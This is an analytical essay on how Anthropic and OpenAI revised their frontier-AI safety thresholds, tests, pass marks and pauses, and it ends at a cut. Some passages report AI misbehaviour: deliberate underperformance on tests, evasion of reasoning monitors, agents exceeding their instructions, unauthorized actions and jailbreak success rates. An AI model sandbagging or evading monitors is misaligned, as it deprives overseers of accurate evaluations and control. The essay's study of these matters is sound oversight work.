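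Anthropic has already both tightened and loosened the new policy. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but staff who can read the full report are one of the few checks on what Anthropic leaves out of the public version.

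Finally, other companies may copy the loosened requirements without the Risk Reports and published safety goals that accompany them. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and Williams and Freund note that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. They hope these companies will copy the reports and goals too. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. This could raise standards, though Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. Williams and Freund also suggest duties that would have added little burden for Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

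### Where the seven questions help

The seven questions separate the insider exclusion quite clearly from the other two changes. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion concerns the threat, and the company published it before activating the standard, though only by eight days. But the old duty did not apply to the model in hand, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it revised the standard because it was about to fall short. Anthropic could answer that question by stating whether its security in May 2025 met the October 2024 wording.

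OpenAI's clause does best on early publication, because the company wrote down the grounds for an adjustment before using them. If OpenAI ever invokes the clause, a rival's system should count as new evidence only if it changes the risk and not just the competition.

Version 3.0 rests on an argument about competition rather than evidence about what any model can do. Such an argument can be a reason to change the response to a crossed threshold, but not to move the threshold itself, so the redefined AI research threshold in the same document needed a separate justification. Anthropic kept its existing protections for current models, so the rewrite did not loosen the safeguards on anything it had already released. The competition argument was not new, since Anthropic had anticipated careless rivals in its 2024 footnote. It published its reasons for dropping the pause on the day the change took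 effect.

Answering the questions cannot show whether a pause by one company alone would reduce the danger. That depends on how much dangerous use and research would move to less careful companies, which Anthropic did not estimate in either the policy or the announcement.

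## Changing the tests while the written threshold stays the same

A developer can loosen a threshold without editing its written policy. Anthropic's old level 4 threshold described a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", and OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices. Neither phrase includes a test. Staff later choose the tasks, pass marks and testing conditions, and those choices determine how capable a model must be before anyone declares that it has crossed the threshold.

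### How testing choices move the line

The choice of tasks alone can determine the result. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat most of Anthropic's pass marks on short, well-defined research tasks, but staff said it could not yet manage a week of ordinary, ambiguous work. Testing only one kind of task would have given a clear answer, but that answer would have depended on which kind the developer chose.

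Elicitation can matter just as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. It achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one, so changing the setup raised the result from just under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40. Extra attempts also help. A model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which was all that Anthropic's 2023 policy required.

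The way a developer scores refusals can determine whether a model's result falls above or below a fixed mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, compared with the experts' mark of 80%. Astra refused many of the questions, and counting each refusal as a correct answer raises its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, but a developer that used the lower one could have reported that the model was well below the experts' mark on the same questions.

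A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed without being told to.

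Models improve during training, and people later find better ways to use them, so a developer that tests rarely may learn months late that a model has crossed the threshold. Expert opinion can also change the threshold in practice. It lowers the threshold if experts may only call for more caution when a score is low, but can raise it if they may also discount a high score.

### One score and two pass marks

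The result of a test depends on both the pass mark and the burden of proof. Suppose a developer sets the pass mark at 65%, and a model answers 60% of 145 questions correctly. Allowing for luck, the model's true success rate on questions like these probably lies between 52% and 68% (the 95% interval), so it could be above or below the pass mark.

Under rule-out, the developer has to show that the model is below 65%. It can't, because the interval runs up to 68%, so the duties begin. Under rule-in, someone has to show that the model is above 65%. Nobody can, because the interval starts at 52%, so the duties do not begin. If the developer then raises the pass mark to 70%, the whole interval is below it, and the duties do not begin under either standard.

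| Pass mark | Burden of proof | Do duties begin for this model? | Lowest score at which they would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Rule-out | Yes | About 57% |
| 65% | Rule-in | No | About 72% |
| 70% | Rule-out | No | About 63% |
| 70% | Rule-in | No | About 77% |

The last column shows the threshold in practice, which ranges over 20 points although the policy's description of the danger never changes.

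Rule-out and rule-in also give developers opposite incentives about how many questions to ask. Under rule-out with a 65% line, the developer could legitimately clear this model by asking four times as many questions. If the score stayed at 60%, the interval would narrow to between 56% and 64%, which is entirely below the line. Under rule-in, a developer that wants to avoid duties benefits from asking fewer questions and leaving the model's ability uncertain. With only 36 questions, a model would have to score about 81% before anyone could show that it was above 65%.

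### Anthropic's first year of testing

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with its first policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late on a three-month schedule. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer between the level that triggers a warning and the level of real concern. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

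The three days matter least, since staff used them to improve the elicitation. Anthropic also had a fair case that its new autonomy tasks were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The weak elicitation is more worrying because it can only make a model look less capable than it is. The missing buffer is worse still, because the buffer made it safe to wait for the next test. Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

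Anthropic tightened its testing by starting to track gaps in elicitation. But it also extended the testing interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. With the longer interval, effective compute could outgrow a sixfold buffer between tests. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that improvements made after training multiply effective compute about threefold a year, or 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Combined with a fourfold increase from training, effective compute could grow at most about 5.3-fold between tests on the old schedule and 6.9-fold on the new one.

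The same update ended the use of prespecified tests as automatic triggers. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks automatically counted as crossing the line. Under version 2.0, staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the report had shown this.

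This was stricter in one respect, because the company had to argue for safety rather than point to a score. The old policy had never fully specified its tests either, but an outsider could have applied the 50% rule to a published result, which was impossible with an argument that staff had yet to write. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, is no more specific. In it, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. By then Anthropic had also dropped the requirement to show that a model was below the AI research threshold, the strict burden of proof that had replaced the fixed test.

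### The staff survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision

The February 2026 judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on opinion once automated tests stop giving a clear answer. Three months earlier, Anthropic had surveyed 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, recruiting mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. Its stated rule was that the survey would help rule out a threshold crossing if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of them thought it could, and the median estimate was twofold.

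For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff and set no pass mark. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, reasoning that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic asked whether three months of work on better tools would give the model a more than 50% chance of being able to take over an entry-level researcher's job. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

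Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16 and based its decision that Opus 4.6 was below level 4 primarily on this survey.

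METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the same survey, which Anthropic also used in its February Risk Report. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question during follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 people out of 16. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure on them. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

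The most serious problem was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, even though a 40% chance would not rule out a crossing. The sample was also small. Even if one in six of Anthropic's researchers disagreed, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

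The missing pass mark probably did not change the outcome. Opus 4.6 would have passed under the rule for Opus 4.5, even on the first answers. Only 5 of the 16 thought a replacement was possible or likely, and the median productivity gain was again twofold. The comparison is rough because the question and the mix of staff had changed. Anthropic also had some evidence independent of the survey. In its records of how staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

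METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic relied on a staff survey to go ahead after its formal methods had stopped working, though he considered every other company's system worse. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a stronger one.

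Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but a model disposed to hide its capabilities would have had an opportunity to do so.

### A pass mark moved from 4.5 errors to 1.8

Anthropic changed a pass mark in the same round of testing. In one trial for its higher weapons threshold, experts with PhDs wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without the model's help. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each set of instructions. Fewer failures suggest a more dangerous model, and Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. It lowered this to 1.8 in February 2026, so a model has to help people considerably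 more before the result counts as a warning sign.

Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the mark, because even one critical failure would probably ruin the work. The arithmetic partly supports this. If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently, about 1 set of instructions in 180 would have none at an average of 4.5, compared with about 1 in 7 at an average of 1.8. By this measure the old mark was very cautious, but the new one seems late for an early warning about a potentially catastrophic weapon. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new figure better represented the obstacles people would face in the physical world, but it did not explain why it chose 1.8 rather than, say, 3.

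The change did not affect the outcome for Opus 4.6, because people using it averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is on the safe side of both the old and new marks. Anthropic published both marks and the result, so any reader can check this. But earlier models had been getting closer to the old mark, with averages of 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 8.4 for Opus 4 and 5.8 for Opus 4.5. These figures are hard to compare because participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The extra time with Opus 4.5 may explain part of the apparent progress, and Opus 4.6 may have done worse than its predecessor because its trial was shorter.

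### OpenAI's rebuilt exploit test

OpenAI had a better reason for changing a test in the summer of 2026. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the replacement test, which contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

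Outsiders can check this reason without knowing what OpenAI's staff were thinking. Disclosure dates are public, and anyone with suitable access to Astra could assemble another set of recent flaws and see whether its score falls. But they have to take OpenAI's word for the exact scores on its internal version.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the new test could have given OpenAI a reason to place Astra below the threshold. OpenAI instead concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, citing the new test and experiments in which experts watched Astra attack real software. The new test would have been justified even if its results had supported placing Astra below the threshold, but OpenAI would then have needed to show that the new flaws were as hard to exploit as the old ones.

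### An automated intern below the High threshold

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI stated in Astra's system card that the model did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Three days later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". A reader could reasonably ask how both can be true.

OpenAI defines High as an impact equal to giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, so the two statements do not contradict each other. People also still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would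 take a person four to eight hours.

But the High threshold is about impact, and OpenAI's figures on impact are less reassuring. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an hour of an agent's work were worth a third of an hour of a good mid-career engineer's, this would amount to one such assistant per researcher on average. However, the threshold refers to every researcher, and use was uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. An agent's hour may also be worth much less than a third of an engineer's. OpenAI did not estimate its value, which would largely settle whether the threshold had been met.

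In the system card, OpenAI relied on five tests of research skills. It explicitly compared only one with the High threshold. In that test, Astra had to solve 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI described as below its indicative mark, but the text doesn't state the mark. With only 41 bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. If ruling out High capability requires the whole interval to fall below the mark, this score would be low enough only if the mark were above about 88%.

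The two announcements are therefore consistent as worded, but the published evidence does not establish that Astra was below High. OpenAI had little to gain from wrongly placing it below High, because the only duty specific to High self-improvement is a security standard that Astra already had to meet because of its biology abilities. Declaring High would mainly have signaled that preparations for fully automated research should be well advanced, as OpenAI's framework expects by that level.

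### Saturated tests and unwelcome results

Developers often say they are retiring a test because it is saturated, which usually means that models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate a strong model from a stronger one. Replacing such a test is good practice. Replacing a test because a model has just scored on the wrong side of its cutoff is very different, but a developer can describe both in the same way.

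In Anthropic's test of training small language models, Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup against a mark of 4, so the mark had clearly stopped being useful. On a broader set of research tasks, however, it scored 0.61 against a mark of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had already passed with 0.604. That score is far from perfect, so the test could still have measured progress, but it could no longer show that the model was below level 4. Anthropic nevertheless described its task-based tests for ruling out level 4 as saturated. In its defence, it had set the 0.6 mark conservatively and had said that higher scores would call for closer scrutiny, not that they would prove a model had reached level 4. But that scrutiny consisted largely of the staff survey.

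OpenAI handled a similar change more openly in biology. While replacing two of its three tests for the Critical level, it ran the old ones on Astra a final time. Astra scored 0% on one, against a mark of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a mark of 90%. It also scored below the mark on all four tests in the new set, so its rating did not depend on the switch. OpenAI gave specific reasons for dropping the old tests. For example, the name of a software setting in one test revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some early versions of the model had detected this.

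For an outsider to tell a worn-out test from an unwelcome result, the developer would have to publish:

- the scores of the current model and several earlier ones on the old test, which show whether models are near the maximum or have only just passed the line;
- the dates when it set the pass mark, saw the current model's score and decided to retire the test;
- the number of attempts, the tools and the treatment of refusals in both tests;
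- the wording of any survey, the answers people could choose from, and their replies before anyone followed up;
- the score of at least one older model on the new test.

A developer can convert the old threshold to the new test by comparing how an older model scores on both. Heron, the hypothetical model, scored 64 on its original questions, where the alarm was 60, and 51 on a harder set. Suppose that an older model called Egret scored 58 on the original questions and 45 on the harder ones. Both models scored 13 points lower on the harder set, so an alarm of 60 on the old test corresponds to about 47 on the new one, and Heron's 51 is still above it. A developer that left the alarm at 60 would in practice have raised the threshold by about 13 points, while truthfully reporting that neither the policy nor the alarm score had changed. Two models give only a rough conversion, and it fails if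 either model's training data included some of the original questions. The developer should then also report the scores without those questions.

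## What companies did when a model reached an unchanged threshold

The wording of thresholds would hardly matter if companies ignored them. The best evidence that a threshold constrains a developer is a case where a model reached it and the developer did not change its wording.

### Two precautionary crossings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out the need for them as clearly as it had for earlier models. The company filtered conversations for requests for help with the weapons that ASL-3 covers, and it limited how fast data could leave its systems to slow any theft of the model's weights. The protections were ready by launch, so they did not delay the release.

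OpenAI's first High rating in biology followed a similar course. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security. A month later it gave the rating to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI again acted under uncertainty, saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It released the product with the extra safeguards on the day it announced the rating.

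A threshold works best when it makes a company prepare early. Both companies expected their models to reach the thresholds and did the work they had promised while they still had time. A critic could say that the thresholds stopped nothing, since neither release was visibly late, but early preparation can also prevent a delay. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, would have avoided its four-month wait if it had started the outside testing four months sooner.

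Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and OpenAI had rewritten its biology threshold three months before releasing ChatGPT agent, so neither case is a perfect test of how a company acts when a model reaches an unchanged threshold.

### Astra, from doubt to release in 27 days

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack is a harder test. OpenAI had not changed the wording for almost 16 months when its Astra model reached the threshold, and it had never said which safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified them. The company had some warning, because it had released its first model rated High for cyberattack in February 2026.

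On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September. In between, it paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time.

| Work | What OpenAI held back | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of Astra inside the company | Those that fell short of new security controls, from 7 August | One by one, with many still paused on 18 August |
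| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | All of it for two weeks, on unstated dates | Smaller runs by 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The whole run, still on hold on 18 August | 28 August |
| Smaller experimental runs | Some of them | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Public release of Astra | The release, from an unstated earlier date | 3 September |

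This was less than a halt, since activities that already met the new controls could continue and OpenAI never reported stopping all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan on 7 August as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, and said that the framework required this, although the framework itself uses a stronger verb than "slow".

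The two-week pause in training drew the most attention, but the threshold probably did not cause it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the company's first pause in development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. But on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it began by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and that it used the time to harden its training systems.

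The threshold is more likely to have prompted the restrictions that began on 7 August. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more isolated environments and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It had previously required such monitoring only for training and evaluations. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI says the new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research.

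OpenAI also deserves credit for acting before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. If it had waited, its duties would have begun on 1 September, four days after the largest training run restarted and two days before the release.

### Safeguards specified after the crossing

On one reading, OpenAI followed its framework. Under the framework, development should stop until safeguards existed, but the company did not have to write them in advance. That is a sensible rule for a danger nobody has seen yet. In April 2025, OpenAI could hardly have known how a model like Astra would behave. By August 2026, it could use what it had learned that summer to design new tests, including one with planted targets that a model was not supposed to attack. With its production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

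The less generous reading is that a company can always meet a standard it writes after seeing the model. Heron's developer could promise to stop work until it had specified adequate safeguards, then specify its existing filter the same day and continue. OpenAI did far more than that, but the wording of the duty didn't require it to. OpenAI itself decided what a Critical model needed, which work already qualified and when Astra was safe enough to release.

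OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of attempts that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but it's unclear whether 8.5% is low enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacker would still face OpenAI's other filters and monitoring. OpenAI published no pass mark for refusals on 18 August. If it had said then that Astra must refuse at least 90% of these requests, the model could have failed that test when it was evaluated against the results two weeks later.

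OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But Astra was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Those monitors are one of the main safeguards OpenAI added for Astra. The company released the model anyway, judging the risk small enough because Astra broke fewer rules when nobody was telling it to.

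OpenAI also limited what it released. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, the ability that had crossed the threshold. The company lost some business because of this restriction.

The duty therefore had some effect in August, but mostly because of how OpenAI chose to interpret it. A company under more commercial pressure could have complied with the same wording and done much less.

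### The framework that OpenAI has promised to rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws. By 18 August, it wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to bring the new safeguards together across training and release.

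OpenAI was still writing rules for training after Astra's release. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress. OpenAI had restarted its own largest run a month earlier, before settling this general standard, though it had set new requirements for that run.

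OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether the Critical cyber threshold will change. The company could keep the threshold and make the safeguards it used for Astra the written minimum for later models. That would turn a hurried decision into a rule that outsiders could check. It could instead raise the threshold, arguing that Astra crossed it and no catastrophe followed, though the safeguards may have prevented one. If OpenAI changes the threshold, readers will need to know whether Astra would still be above it.

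### Pauses without a threshold

Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, with no obvious connection to a capability threshold. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Astra's predecessor had crossed the Critical threshold and still reached the public within four weeks.

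Anthropic's decisions in November raise the question of cause more sharply. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing launches among the company's voluntary practices. The decision with firm dates was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

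*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining the delay. He wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and that no incident had prompted the decision. He did not mention a capability threshold in the quoted passage.

Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, but its policy probably did not require the delay, because both conditions for a mandatory delay depend on evidence about competitors. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to show that no competitor is close, and he did not claim that rivals had contained the risk. Meeting the threshold may still have influenced his judgement, because one of the resulting duties is to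 improve security against the best-resourced attackers, and the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights.

Anthropic also faced other pressures, any of which could have led it to pause the release without a threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that several prominent safety researchers had left in recent months.

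Defenders of Anthropic's February rewrite can point to this delay. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the rewrite replaced explicit talk of pausing with softer language, but the company still slowed down nine months later. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Nolan reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

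The six-week delay may set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two or three days, about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (quoted in a report carried by Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026).

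Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. On his figures, a standing 14-day wait would delay automation several times as much as a much longer one-off pause. But Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so it could choose to end it.

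Investors also seem to have had little objection to the company slowing down. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading has many causes. A company that investors reward for caution has less need of a threshold to make it cautious. Thresholds matter more when caution is unpopular, and a discretionary pause in good times is weak evidence of what a company would do then. Amodei seems to accept some of this for the industry as a whole, since he wants governments to be able to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

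### How much a few declared crossings can prove

Companies added extra safeguards after all three declared crossings, by Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. Three cases are a small sample, though. If companies added safeguards after only half of declared crossings, three in a row would still happen one time in eight. The cases also come from two companies that watch each other closely, so they are not really independent.

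A bigger problem is that outsiders count a crossing only when a company announces one. If a company avoids its duties by judging a model to be just below the threshold, the case isn't counted, so declared crossings will make thresholds look more binding than they are. The record should also include near misses such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic placed below its old research threshold based on a staff survey.

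Even when a company pauses work after declaring that a model crossed a threshold, the threshold may not have caused the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026 for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one such case, in which Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests. Still, the cases show that a threshold can lead a company to restrict its work. OpenAI restricted work on Astra the day after it decided that it could not rule out a crossing, and gave the framework as its reason.

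Outsiders can tell when a company announced safeguards, but they usually have to trust that the company implemented them. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 looked complete in May 2025, even though its filters had a gap on the platforms that contractors used.

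## Change logs, outside tracking and legal duties to explain revisions

Outsiders can check a policy's wording more easily than the safeguards behind it, as long as the company keeps the old text online and describes the differences accurately.

### What each company publishes

Anthropic lists every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page, with the date each took effect. By late May 2026, it had updated the policy seven times and published redlines for four of those updates. The three without redlines include the two largest, versions 2.0 and 3.0. Leaving out a redline for a complete rewrite is understandable, since almost every line would be marked, but readers then have to find each dropped commitment themselves. The other update without a redline, version 2.1, was short and split the AI research threshold in two, so a redline would have been easy to produce.

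Anthropic keeps older versions of its policy, but version 3.4 does not commit it to doing so. That version commits the company to keeping the current policy on its website and recording what changed. Anthropic does promise to keep old copies of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals that accompanies the policy. Its archive of former goals gives each goal's original wording, the date the company set it, the target date and the date it came off the list. Anthropic also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. The policy contains no similar statement about capability thresholds.

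Google DeepMind explains less. Its April 2026 framework describes only the newest changes, so readers must compare it with earlier versions to find out what happened to the two critical capability levels the company has dropped since 2024.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officials usually make the final decision on a Risk Report, so the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can also propose moving it. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers but is only consulted on policy changes.

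Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's leadership can revise the Preparedness Framework however it wants. He notes that the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or fire him, but he has little faith in that check.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document published in May 2026, has a more formal procedure for updates. Any of seven officials or groups may propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval.

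None of these procedures guarantees outsiders time to object. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to publish the changelog and its reasons after it materially updates its compliance document. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework just before releasing its o3 model.

### Gaps in the logs

OpenAI listed its 2025 changes in Appendix A of the new framework. Mowshowitz says the list is incomplete and tells readers not to rely on it as a changelog. His warning is a reason to compare the two versions, but because he does not say which changes are missing, it isn't evidence that OpenAI hid any particular change.

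In his own comparison, Mowshowitz notes that the new framework drops the 2023 version's category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. As he describes the new approach, OpenAI will revise the framework once such a danger becomes known. Revision is then one of the company's safety measures, so a reliable record of revisions matters more.

Even with a complete list of changes, people could disagree about whether each one loosens or tightens a threshold. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had strengthened its biology thresholds and left its cyberattack thresholds essentially unchanged. Taken literally, the new text removes two ways of crossing a biology threshold and makes the cyberattack thresholds somewhat easier to cross. A company could reduce this confusion by labelling each change as a loosening or a tightening and giving an example of a model that the old and new wordings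 would treat differently.

Anthropic describes its updates in two places, and the descriptions do not always match.

| Update | On the version page | In the policy's changelog |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | "Minor updates", including a new commitment to reconsider thresholds | The same, plus the end of an older commitment to define tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A "minor revision" to a footnote on insiders | The same change, with reasons |
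| 3.0, February 2026 | A brief summary and a link to the reasoning | A link to the reasoning |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Two clarifications, neither significant | Three changes, one of them partly substantive |

The first row matters most because someone who read only the version page would have learned about the new commitment, but not that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

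It is also unclear when Anthropic dropped the commitment. Anthropic wrote in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, which could describe a new decision or an earlier one. The much longer entry for version 2.0 does not mention it. If the commitment was already missing from the text in October 2024, Anthropic logged its removal more than five months late.

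In the changelog for version 3.1, Anthropic called the edits "mostly clarificatory" but conceded that redefining the AI research threshold had changed some of the substance. It made that concession nowhere else. The changelog also lists a change to how Anthropic uses staff feedback on Risk Reports, which the version page omits. The changelog is therefore more useful than the version page to a reader deciding whether to open the redline.

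Anthropic left some changes out of the changelog, such as the 2024 exception for careless rivals and the July 2026 requirement that further acceleration be likely and not just possible. People found these changes by comparing the old and new policies, which they could do because Anthropic had kept the old ones.

Two other practices at Anthropic could catch omissions from its changelog. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including both rewritten thresholds. The company also promises to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could compare the changelog with the policy text, but would not judge whether a revision was wise.

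### Outsiders who compare the versions

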